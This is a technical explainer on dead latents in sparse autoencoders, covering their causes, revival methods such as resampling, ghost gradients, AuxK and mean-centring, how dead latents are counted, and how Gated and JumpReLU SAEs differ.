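# Dead latents in Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders

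## Why latents die and how earlier autoencoders revived them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers use SAEs because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, while many dictionary directions respond to something a person can name. Each dictionary entry is called a latent ("feature" or "neuron" in many papers) and has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that writes it back. An SAE's width is its number of latents, which ranges from a few hundred in small experiments to tens of millions in the largest.

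An SAE takes one activation vector $x$ at a time, which for a language model usually means the activations at one token, and computes

$$z_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = s(z_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder gives every latent a score, its pre-activation. The sparsity step $s$ sets low scores to zero, and the latents that stay above zero fire. The decoder multiplies each firing latent's direction by its activation, sums the results and adds back the bias $b$. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. L0, the average number of latents that fire on one token, measures sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and adds to the loss an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations times a coefficient $\lambda$. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest scores, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.

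A latent is dead if, on a given sample of tokens, it never fires or fires less often than a chosen cut-off. It uses memory and compute but adds nothing to the reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) cites an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

Death tends to last, and the reason is the chain rule. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on latent $i$'s encoder direction $w_i$ is

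$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\; s'(z_{\text{pre},i})\;(x-b).$$

Wherever the sparsity step outputs zero for that latent, $s'$ is zero and so is the whole product. The gradient on the decoder direction is proportional to $z_i$, so it is also zero. A latent that is inactive throughout a batch therefore gets no gradient from that batch. It can become active again only if something else in the SAE changes, such as the shared bias or the active latents.

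That explains why dead latents stay dead, but not how they became dead. In February 2024, Anthropic researchers hypothesized that latents that fire extremely rarely never learned a useful decoder direction, so the gradient pushes them back down on the few tokens where they do fire. Later work found that many latents are already inactive before the first training step.

### Latents that start out dead

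In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identically configured TopK SAEs on models of text, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In the protein model ESM3, the dead fraction ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

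They traced the difference to the average activation $\mu$. At initialisation the biases are zero, so a latent's pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The term $w_i\cdot\mu$ adds the same amount to a latent's score on every token. Suppose one dimension of the activations sits near 1,000 on every token while the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with weight +0.01 on that dimension gets +10 from it and fires on every token, while a latent with weight −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. In a TopK SAE, even a latent with a positive score may not fire, because the latents best aligned with $\mu$ take the $k$ places on token after token.

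The size of the problem depends on one ratio, $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension. The derivation is short. Encoder directions start as random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, so across latents the constant term is roughly normal with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, and the varying term has a typical standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ tokens the varying term peaks at about $C$ of its own standard deviations, where $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $N$ = 100,000, $C$ is 4.26. A latent whose constant term lies further below zero than that peak can never fire. The dimension $d$ cancels, which leaves

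$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma).$$

For a TopK SAE of width $n$ the bar is higher than zero: it is the score that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed. The same steps give

$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi(t_k - C/\gamma), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n).$$

With $\gamma$ = 10, $k$ = 64 and a width of 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42 and $C/\gamma$ is 0.426. By these formulas, $\Phi(-0.426)$, or about 33%, of latents always have a negative pre-activation, and $\Phi(1.994)$, or about 98%, never reach the top 64, including those that are always negative. At $\gamma$ = 3 the figures are 8% and 84%. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, they approach 50% and $1-k/n$, which is 99.2% here.

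Simon and colleagues checked this against 454 combinations of model and layer, with no fitted parameters. The Spearman rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for always-negative latents and 0.89 for latents that never reach the top $k$. These correlations show that $\gamma$ ranks layers well, but not that it predicts each layer's percentage accurately. On some ESM2 and ESM3 layers, the formula overpredicted the number of always-negative latents by 5–15%, because heavy-tailed activations occasionally lift a latent that a normal distribution would leave below zero. Each token also needs to be normalised before computing $\gamma$, as Simon and colleagues did, because differences in vector length between tokens otherwise inflate $\sigma$ and hide the problem.

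Only 87 of the 454 combinations come from text models, all of them small (GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT). For every language model in the suite, at least one training configuration ended with no dead latents. So on text, $\gamma$ predicts how many latents start out dead, but a fair number of those may recover.

### Resampling, ghost gradients and a better starting point

The early remedies all try to get a gradient to latents that have none. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained ReLU SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model and saw some latents stop firing during training. They revived these latents by resampling, which meant periodically resetting the encoder weights of latents that had not fired for many steps to match data points that the SAE was reconstructing badly. A reset latent should fire on at least some inputs, so it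 receives gradients again. Resampling let an SAE of a given width represent more features, but by January 2024 Anthropic had reported that very large SAEs could easily have more than half their latents dead in spite of it.

That report came with a replacement, ghost gradients, which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton described in the January instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The procedure adds a term to the loss:

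1. Run the SAE as usual and keep the residual, the part of $x$ that the reconstruction missed.
2. Run it again with only the latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens, using an exponential in place of the ReLU.
3. Rescale the output of those latents to half the length of the residual, treating the scale factor as a constant when computing gradients.
4. Take the squared error between the residual and that output, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss (again as a constant), and add it to the total.

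The exponential is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. Because the dead latents' output is deliberately made too small, that gradient tends to push their pre-activations up. Jermyn and Templeton found very few dead latents afterwards, often none, and results at least as good as resampling for the same number of live latents. However, the method roughly doubled the compute. It is also easy to implement incorrectly, and *A note on ghost grads* mentions several implementations that seemed mistaken.

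Anthropic soon moved away from ghost gradients. The March instalment of *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that, after bug fixes and other changes to training, several earlier interventions no longer meaningfully improved results. The January note now refers readers to that update for the team's revised view of ghost gradients.

The changes themselves appeared in the April instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In the 2023 recipe every decoder direction had length one. The new recipe lets the lengths vary and weights each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction $d_i$:

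$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\|d_i\|.$$

This is the RI-L1 penalty (for "reparameterisation-invariant"). With a plain L1 penalty and no constraint on the lengths of the decoder directions, training could halve every activation and double every decoder direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The weighting prevents this. The recipe also starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the same direction it writes. Both biases start at zero, and $\lambda$ rises from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, so training begins without sparsity pressure.

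With this set-up, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, where a dead latent is one that has not activated for 10 million samples. The team dropped both resampling and ghost gradients. It is hard to say which part of the set-up kept latents alive. Anthropic regarded the new penalty as the most important change, but the team was trying to lower the loss and had not tested every choice separately.

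### AuxK

OpenAI's answer, published two months later, was the AuxK loss. During training, Gao and colleagues flag a latent as dead after about 10 million tokens without firing. They then take the 512 flagged latents with the highest pre-activations ($k_{\text{aux}}$ = 512) and ask them to reconstruct the error $e = x-\hat{x}$ that the live latents leave behind. If $\hat{e}$ is that reconstruction, the full loss is

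$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2.$$

The idea is close to ghost gradients, with a small fixed coefficient in place of the rescaling and no exponential.

In their ablations without any mitigation, up to 90% of latents died. With both AuxK and the transposed initialisation, only 7% (still more than a million) were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens. The difference can't be attributed to AuxK alone, because the initialisation also changed and the 7% comes from one particular run.

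A more direct comparison comes from work on search. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings for medical search, with an extra loss that rewards matching queries to relevant documents. On Google's Gemini embeddings, at a width of 9,216 and averaged over three seeds, AuxK changed the dead fraction as follows:

| $k$ | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
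|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 0.4% |
| 128 | 14.1% | 2.0% |

The revived latents did not improve the search. Retrieval quality stayed level on the training domain. On other medical collections, it stayed level in seven of ten comparisons and fell in three, with the ranking score on one collection dropping from 39.6 to 33.1. A low dead fraction evidently did not guarantee a more useful SAE here, although whole-document embeddings differ considerably from the token activations that most SAEs work on.

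AuxK also gives no gradient to a latent whose pre-activation is always negative, because the auxiliary loss passes the dead latents through a ReLU and such a latent contributes nothing to $\hat{e}$. Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. At $\gamma$ = 20, latents that had only missed the top $k$ recovered within about 200,000 steps, with or without AuxK, because the latents that fired on every input shrank once they had learned to reproduce the mean. The always-negative latents recovered only as the bias $b$ moved slowly towards $\mu$, and they never recovered when the team froze the bias.

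The bias can take a very long time to reach $\mu$. An encoder weight's gradient scales with the input it multiplies, but the bias's gradient does not, so live latents learn to reproduce a large mean well before the bias does. Little error then remains to move the bias. At $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias covered 99% of the distance to $\mu$ in about 200,000 steps. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

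AuxK did not speed this up, but it did prevent some new deaths. The shrinking that opens places in the top $k$ also pushes other latents below zero, and AuxK keeps many of them from falling that far. For $\gamma$ between 10 and 20, this could make the difference between full recovery and lasting death. When $\gamma$ was about 30 or higher, most of the dead latents had been negative from the start, and AuxK made little difference. These synthetic SAEs had only 100 latents each, but the same pattern appeared on AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. In all three, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

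This may be why AuxK worked so well on the Gemini embeddings. Bouchacourt and Brison had started the bias at the centre of the data, so a large mean should have left few of their latents stuck below zero.

### Mean-centring and its limits

If a large mean causes the deaths, subtracting it should prevent them. This is equivalent to starting $b$ at $\mu$, and it removes the constant term from every pre-activation. Simon and colleagues found that, before any training, centring cut the dead fraction from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3. At the end of training on a middle layer of ESM3 ($\gamma$ about 8), around 75% of latents were dead without any remedy and about 25% with AuxK, while the centred SAE still had almost none. The extra live latents were also useful, since a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared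 with 73 for an uncentred SAE four times as wide. Centring changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low.

Bricken and colleagues had already started their bias at the activation mean in 2023, but Anthropic's April 2024 recipe dropped this step and started the biases at zero. Simon and colleagues add a way to tell when centring matters, and they warn that the arithmetic mean can be a poor centre. In four of their 19 models, a few tokens with enormous activations distort it. On one layer of ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 89% after centring on the arithmetic mean, and none after centring on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations). They recommend the geometric median as the default and compute it from only 500 tokens.

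Even with centring, 73% of latents for Evo1, a genomic model, were dead at initialisation and about 58% were dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance, so the few latents that align with those directions fill the top $k$ on every input. PCA whitening, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, reduced the initial dead fraction to zero. It also changes what the SAE optimises, because directions that barely varied now count as much as the dominant ones. The team suggests whitening only where the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of directions that carry substantial variance) is below about 2% of their dimension.

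Most of these results concern TopK SAEs, but an appendix covers ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (in which each latent fires only above its own learned threshold). Centring helped both, though it cannot prevent deaths caused by the sparsity penalty. A centred ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 began with no dead latents, but about 80% died during training at the highest L1 coefficient tried. Ghost gradients partly helped with these deaths and did not fix those caused by a large mean. Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential of a very negative pre-activation is too small to produce a useful gradient. Excessive learning rates also killed latents, whether or not the activations were centred.

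For JumpReLU, centring helped most clearly on two image models, reducing the dead fraction from 62.8% to zero on DINOv2-L and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The centred JumpReLU SAEs also had no dead latents on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, but more than 640 latents fired per input, over ten times the target of 64. An SAE with that many active latents would probably have few dead ones even without centring, so these two results are weak evidence that centring solved the problem.

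## Counting dead latents from firing frequencies

The number of dead latents in an SAE depends on the sample and the cut-off. For a finished SAE, the procedure for counting them is:

1. Run the language model and the SAE on text that the SAE did not see in training.
2. Drop special tokens, such as padding and the markers for the start and end of a sequence.
3. For each latent, count the tokens on which its activation is above zero.
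4. Divide each count by the number of remaining tokens, $N$. This gives the latent's firing frequency, $f$.
5. Plot a histogram of the frequencies on a log scale, because they can range from more than one token in ten to less than one in a million. Count the latents that never fired separately, since zero has no logarithm.
6. Apply a cut-off, and report it together with $N$.

The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so the average frequency is L0 divided by the width. With 8,192 latents and an L0 of 64, the average latent fires on one token in 128. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 70, it fires on about one in 1,900. A wider SAE with the same L0 therefore needs a larger sample to separate its rare latents from its dead ones.

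BatchTopK SAEs keep the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a latent fires on a token can depend on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) removes this dependence by giving each latent a fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK. It then measures firing frequencies on 35 million tokens.

### The running count and the reported count

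Training code often counts the tokens since each latent last fired. When that count passes a threshold (about 10 million tokens for AuxK), the code flags the latent as dead and applies a remedy such as resampling or AuxK. A paper's results may use a separate count on held-out data. Simon and colleagues, for example, flagged a latent during training if it hadn't fired for 256,000 examples, but reported it as dead only if it never fired on 100,000 held-out examples.

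The running count also lags behind the SAE, whose weights keep changing, so a latent that stopped firing halfway through the window still counts as alive. A short window, however, flags latents that fire only rarely. This error matters more with resampling, which overwrites whatever the latent had learned, than with AuxK, which gives it some extra gradient. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) resampled latents that fired "extremely rarely", but gave no threshold.

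### The published rules

The same paper, which introduced Gated SAEs, gives the percentage of latents that are alive in each SAE. The evaluation used over a million held-out tokens, but the paper does not state a cut-off for counting a latent as dead. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, defines a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) counts latents that never fire on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features.

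| Source | Sample | Dead if the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated paper | over 1 million held-out tokens | (not stated) |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU paper | 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, minus special tokens | fires on fewer than 1 in 10 million tokens |
| Simon and colleagues | 100,000 held-out examples | never fires |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 1 million artificial samples | never fires |
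| Anthropic, April 2024 | 10 million samples | never fires |

The JumpReLU rule is nearly equivalent to the "never fires" rules. Ten thousand sequences of 1,024 tokens make 10.24 million tokens, so the cut-off of one ten-millionth is 1.02 firings, and a latent must fire at least two times to count as alive. If more than 240,000 of those tokens (24 per sequence) are special tokens, fewer than 10 million remain after excluding them, and a single firing is enough.

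With so few firings, luck decides many cases near the cut-off. If firings are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a latent with true frequency $f$ stays silent on $N$ tokens is

$$P(\text{no firings}) = (1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}.$$

A latent that fires once per million tokens has $fN = 1$ on a sample of 1 million tokens, so the probability that it does not fire in the sample is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. On 10.24 million tokens, the probability is $e^{-10.24}$, or about 1 in 28,000.

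| True frequency | Silent on 100,000 tokens | Silent on 1 million | Silent on 10.24 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically never |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 90% | 36% |

A sample needs about $3/f$ tokens for a 95% chance that a latent with firing frequency $f$ fires at least once. Measuring that frequency takes many more tokens. Under the JumpReLU rule, a latent that fires at twice the cut-off frequency still has a 39% chance of counting as dead, because it may fire only once or not at all in the sample.

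A latent is more likely to stay silent on real text than the formula predicts, because firings cluster. A latent for an obscure topic may fire ten times in one document and then not again for a long time. If a latent that averages one firing per million tokens always fires in bursts of ten, the bursts come once per 10 million tokens on average. A sample of 10.24 million tokens then has a 36% chance of containing no firings.

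### Which fractions can be compared

The safest comparisons are within the JumpReLU paper, where the Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs share a language model, a width, a sample and a cut-off. The SAEs in the Gated paper also share all of these except width. To match training compute, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary ReLU SAEs 50% more latents than the Gated ones, which for Gemma-7B, a Google language model, meant 196,608 against 131,072. For these SAEs it is better to compare numbers of live latents than percentages, because a Gated SAE with 90% of its latents alive would have the same number of live latents, about 118,000, as a ReLU SAE with 60% alive.

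The percentages of dead latents in the Gated paper and the JumpReLU paper are not directly comparable. The JumpReLU paper's sample is up to ten times larger, the Gated paper's cut-off is unknown, and the language models differ. The difference in counting alone could produce a gap of a few percentage points, but it could produce a gap of tens of points only if a large part of the dictionary fired at frequencies counted as dead in one paper and not in the other.

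If a latent counts as dead only when it never fires, adding more text can only lower the dead fraction. A result near zero on a small sample is therefore trustworthy, but a high one may include latents that fire rarely. Simon and colleagues found that the dead fractions of their own SAEs level off by about 100,000 examples. Their formula for always-negative latents is consistent with this. With $\gamma$ = 10, the share falls only from about 33% at 100,000 examples to 32% at 1 million. But their standard SAE has 8,192 latents with 64 active at a time, and 100,000 tokens may not be enough for an SAE 16 times as wide. For an SAE of that size, the check should be repeated by plotting the dead fraction against the sample size.

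### Reading a frequency histogram

A histogram of firing frequencies shows how much the dead fraction depends on the cut-off. If few latents lie near the cut-off, moving it changes the fraction little. If many lie just above $1/N$, the lowest frequency the sample can register, then some of the latents that never fired are probably also rare rather than dead, and some of those would fire in a larger sample. Gaps between the leftmost bars appear only because firing counts are whole numbers.

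Rajamanoharan and colleagues plot firing-frequency histograms for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with an L0 of about 70, but leave out every latent that never fired. An empty left-hand side therefore doesn't mean that an SAE has no fully dead latents. In principle, a reader could count them by adding up the bars and subtracting the total from the SAE's width, but the logarithmic vertical axis makes this impractical by eye.

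The right-hand end of the histograms shows latents that fire very often. In the JumpReLU paper, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents form a small separate bump. The Gated SAEs lack the bump but have a shoulder of latents that fire on 1–10% of tokens. With a cut-off of 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high.

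Latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents out of 131,072. But each one adds at least 0.1 to L0, so 78 of them would supply at least 7.8 of the latents active on an average token, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100. They also tended to be less interpretable, although this improved in sparser SAEs. The team expected that a modified loss could reduce their number, but acknowledged that this might shrink JumpReLU's reconstruction advantage over Gated SAEs.

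If many latents fire on almost every input and many others never fire, the activations may have a large mean, and it makes sense to check $\gamma$ before trying a different revival method.

### Live latents that are not useful, and rare ones that are

A latent counts as alive if it fires, which it can do without having learned anything. Rajamanoharan and colleagues included a JumpReLU SAE with random, untrained weights as a baseline for their interpretability tests. They had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, explain what made each latent fire and then predict its activations from the explanation. The predictions were much worse than those for trained SAEs, but their average correlation with the true activations was clearly above zero. So even some apparent interpretability does not prove that training has produced a good latent.

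Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide stronger evidence, because they know the true features in their data and can check each latent against them. One design they tested, the Matching Pursuit SAE, picks latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the input. These SAEs had no dead latents in any setting and the best reconstruction of all the designs, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, reconstruction improved while the match got worse. The SAEs were using all their latents, but partly to fit the overlap between features. Artificial data can't show how common this is in language models, but these results do show that an SAE with no dead latents can still have a poor dictionary.

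Rare latents can also be useful. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports firing frequencies on 500,000 data points and finds no correlation between a latent's frequency and its interpretability score. One of the most interpretable latents, for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm), scored 0.97 out of 1 but fired on only 159 samples, or 0.03%. A count on 1,000 samples would have found no firings of this latent 73% of the time.

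But some rare latents do seem to be failures. At low L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found BatchTopK SAEs with latents that AuxK had not brought back into regular use. These latents still fired occasionally, but far less often than once per detection window. They were probably not tracking rare features. The rarest feature in the data is present in about one sample in 2,000, so a latent that tracked it would fire around 500 times in a million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

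Nobody knows how rare the rarest genuine feature in real text is, so frequency alone can't separate these two cases. Telling them apart requires looking at the tokens on which the rare latent fires. Two or three firings are usually too few to judge, and such a latent is better left undecided until the autoencoder has been run on more text.

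## How DeepMind kept latents alive in Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

Google DeepMind introduced the Gated SAE in April 2024 and the JumpReLU SAE that July. Gated SAEs relied on resampling to revive dead latents, which worked in most places but failed badly in some. JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without any revival method. In both designs, a trained latent fires only when its score passes a learned threshold, so the difference in dead latents must come from training.

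### The gate and its loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE to fix shrinkage rather than dead latents. Shrinkage occurs because an L1 penalty grows with the size of an activation, so training makes activations too small. For example, if the correct activation is 1 and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 1, the loss $(1-z)^2+z$ is lowest at $z = 0.5$.

The Gated SAE avoids this by computing two scores per latent. The gate decides whether the latent fires, and the magnitude path decides how strongly:

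$$\pi_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x-b)+b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \pi_{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(x-b)+b_{\text{mag}},$$

$$z = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}}>0]\odot \text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}}).$$

Both paths use the same encoder direction for a given latent. They differ only in their biases and in a learned positive scale factor, so the gate adds just two parameters per latent. The loss has three parts:

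$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})\|_1}_{\text{sparsity}} + \underbrace{\|x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}))\|^2}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

The sparsity penalty applies to the gate's scores but not to the magnitudes. The auxiliary loss measures the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs $x$ from the gate's scores. The gate's output is a step with zero slope, so the reconstruction loss gives the gate's bias no gradient. Without the auxiliary loss, that bias would get a gradient only from the sparsity penalty, which always pushes the gate towards closing.

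Unlike AuxK, this auxiliary loss does not revive dead latents. A latent enters the loss through $\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})$, which is zero whenever the latent's gate is closed. If the gate stays closed throughout a batch, none of the three parts gives the latent a gradient.

The team therefore used resampling, mostly following Bricken and colleagues. After each resampling, they also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value and raised it back over the next 1,000 steps, presumably to protect the freshly reset weights. Resampling raised L0, which made it hard to compare runs with different settings. Its benefits had generally disappeared after just over a billion tokens, near the end of the Gemma-7B runs, which lasted about 1.2 billion.

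### Alive fractions in the Gated paper

The paper's tables list the alive fraction of every run. The table below summarizes the Gated SAEs on Gemma-7B, all with 131,072 latents. Each cell gives the median, with the lowest and highest values in brackets, rounded to whole percentages. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and an MLP is the feed-forward part of a layer.

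| Layer | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% (36–100%) | 96% (88–99%) | 95% (93–98%) |
| 13 | 99% (64–100%) | 100% (77–100%) | 87% (63–97%) |
| 20 | 98% (55–100%) | 100% (46–100%) | 93% (67–100%) |
| 27 | 32% (29–34%) | 4% (4–6%) | 70% (57–77%) |

At layers 6 to 20, more than 90% of latents stayed alive in 54 of the 74 runs, but no run at layer 27 reached that level. The gate probably isn't the cause, because ordinary ReLU SAEs did even worse at layer 27, with 1–3% of latents alive on the residual stream and under 2% on the MLP output. Setting the layer 27 MLP's output to zero also raised the language model's loss from 2.54 to 26.1, while doing the same at layers 6, 13 and 20 never raised it above 2.8. A large constant component in the activations would fit both observations, and Simon and colleagues later showed that a large mean kills latents.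 But the paper doesn't report the activation means, so this explanation is a guess.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues called feature death "unpredictable" and saw few patterns in which runs it affected. For example, several pairs of ReLU SAE runs on Gemma-7B differ, as far as the tables show, only in learning rate (0.001 or 0.00075). On the residual stream at layer 6, the lower rate more than doubled the fraction of latents alive in all three pairs, for instance from 17% to 39%. At layer 13, it cut that fraction by more than half in two of three pairs, in one case from 65% to 26%. Two Gated runs at layer 6 are listed with the same $\lambda$, learning rate and width, but one kept 45% of its latents alive and the other 92%.

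The tables suggest that, on the residual stream at layers 6 to 20, Gated SAEs trained with a larger sparsity penalty $\lambda$ tended to keep more latents alive. All 20 runs with $\lambda$ of at least 0.0002 kept about 94% or more of their latents alive, while only 4 of the 12 runs with a smaller $\lambda$ got above 90%. We would expect the opposite if the penalty caused the deaths. On attention outputs at layer 20, the strongest penalty went with more deaths (73% alive, against 99.7% at $\lambda$ = 0.0001), but so did some of the weakest penalties. Relaxing the penalty is therefore not a reliable way to keep latents alive in a Gated SAE.

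### When a wider SAE has fewer live latents

On Pythia-2.8B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, early runs on the residual stream lost so many latents that the team mostly used narrower SAEs there. At layer 16, the tables include both sizes:

| Width | Alive fraction | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 63–83% | 20,500–27,000 |
| 131,072 | 30–39% | 39,000–51,000 |

The wider SAEs had four times the parameters and about twice as many live latents, though a much smaller percentage of their latents were alive. Deeper layers also had more dead latents. In the narrow Gated SAEs, about 99% of latents were alive at layer 4, but only 30–41% were at layer 28.

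Dead latents also complicate the paper's main comparison, in which the ReLU SAEs had 50% more latents than the Gated SAEs to match training compute. (An appendix reverses the widths, but the tables match the main text.) On Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 6, the ReLU SAE with the highest alive fraction had 41% fewer alive latents than a Gated SAE. The ReLU SAE had 196,608 latents, of which 38.86%, or about 76,000, were alive. The Gated SAE had 131,072, of which 98.68%, or about 129,000, were alive.

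Some of the Gated SAE's lead at that layer could therefore come from having more live latents rather than from the gate. Layer 20 is a cleaner test because some ReLU SAEs there kept nearly all their latents alive. "Loss recovered" measures how well the language model works when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction, from 0% (as bad as setting the activations to zero) to 100% (as good as with the original activations).

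| Layer | SAE | L0 | Live latents | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ReLU | 25.4 | 76,000 | 97.90% |
| 6 | Gated | 14.3 | 129,000 | 99.35% |
| 20 | ReLU | 46.4 | 196,000 | 97.95% |
| 20 | Gated | 29.3 | 129,000 | 98.62% |

At layer 20, the Gated SAE did better even though it had fewer live latents and a lower L0. So the gated design has a real advantage, but the size of that advantage at layer 6 is uncertain. The ReLU runs also used learning rates 2.5 to 3.3 times as high as those in the Gated runs. Since high learning rates can kill latents, the ReLU SAEs might have kept more alive with lower rates.

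### How a JumpReLU threshold learns

A JumpReLU SAE has a single score per latent and an explicit threshold $\theta_i$ for each:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Its loss replaces the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of latents that fire:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_0.$$

Each firing latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, however large its activation, so the penalty does not shrink activations and the autoencoder needs no separate gate. The thresholds are hard to train because, on any one token, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes which latents fire, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many tokens does change, because raising a threshold switches the latent off on the few tokens where its score was just above the threshold.

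Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average effect from the tokens whose scores fall within a narrow band around the threshold. If $\varepsilon$ is the width of the band (the "bandwidth"), $N$ the number of tokens in the batch and $d_i$ the latent's decoder direction, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{|z_{\text{pre},i}-\theta_i|<\varepsilon/2}\bigl[\,2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})-\lambda\,\bigr].$$

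This is called a pseudo-gradient because it replaces a derivative that is zero almost everywhere. In the brackets, $2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$ is how much the reconstruction error would increase if the latent switched off, and $\lambda$ is how much the penalty would decrease. Training lowers the threshold when the first term is larger and raises it otherwise.

The threshold and the bandwidth both start at 0.001, on activations rescaled to a mean squared length of one, so at first only scores between 0.0005 and 0.0015 can change a threshold. A latent with a score of 0.0007 doesn't fire, but training can still lower its threshold so that it can fire later. A ReLU latent with a score below zero has no threshold that training can lower in this way.

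This can't rescue many latents, though. A latent's threshold falls only if $d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$, averaged over the tokens in the band, exceeds $\lambda/(2\theta_i)$. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used several values of $\lambda$, including 0.0006. With that value and a threshold of 0.001, the average error along the latent's direction would have to exceed 0.3, which is about 30% of the length of a typical activation. The encoder direction gets a gradient only on tokens where the latent fires, and it gets none from the L0 penalty. If all of a latent's scores in a batch are below the band, nothing in the loss changes the latent's encoder, decoder or threshold.

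So the low number of dead latents is probably due to fewer latents dying, rather than more being revived. The L0 penalty may explain why. An L1 penalty lowers a latent's score whenever it fires, so the score of a latent that contributes little can end up permanently below zero. With an L0 penalty, the encoder and decoder are trained only to reconstruct, and the penalty changes only the thresholds. A rising threshold can still silence a latent, but the penalty doesn't lower the latent's score. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

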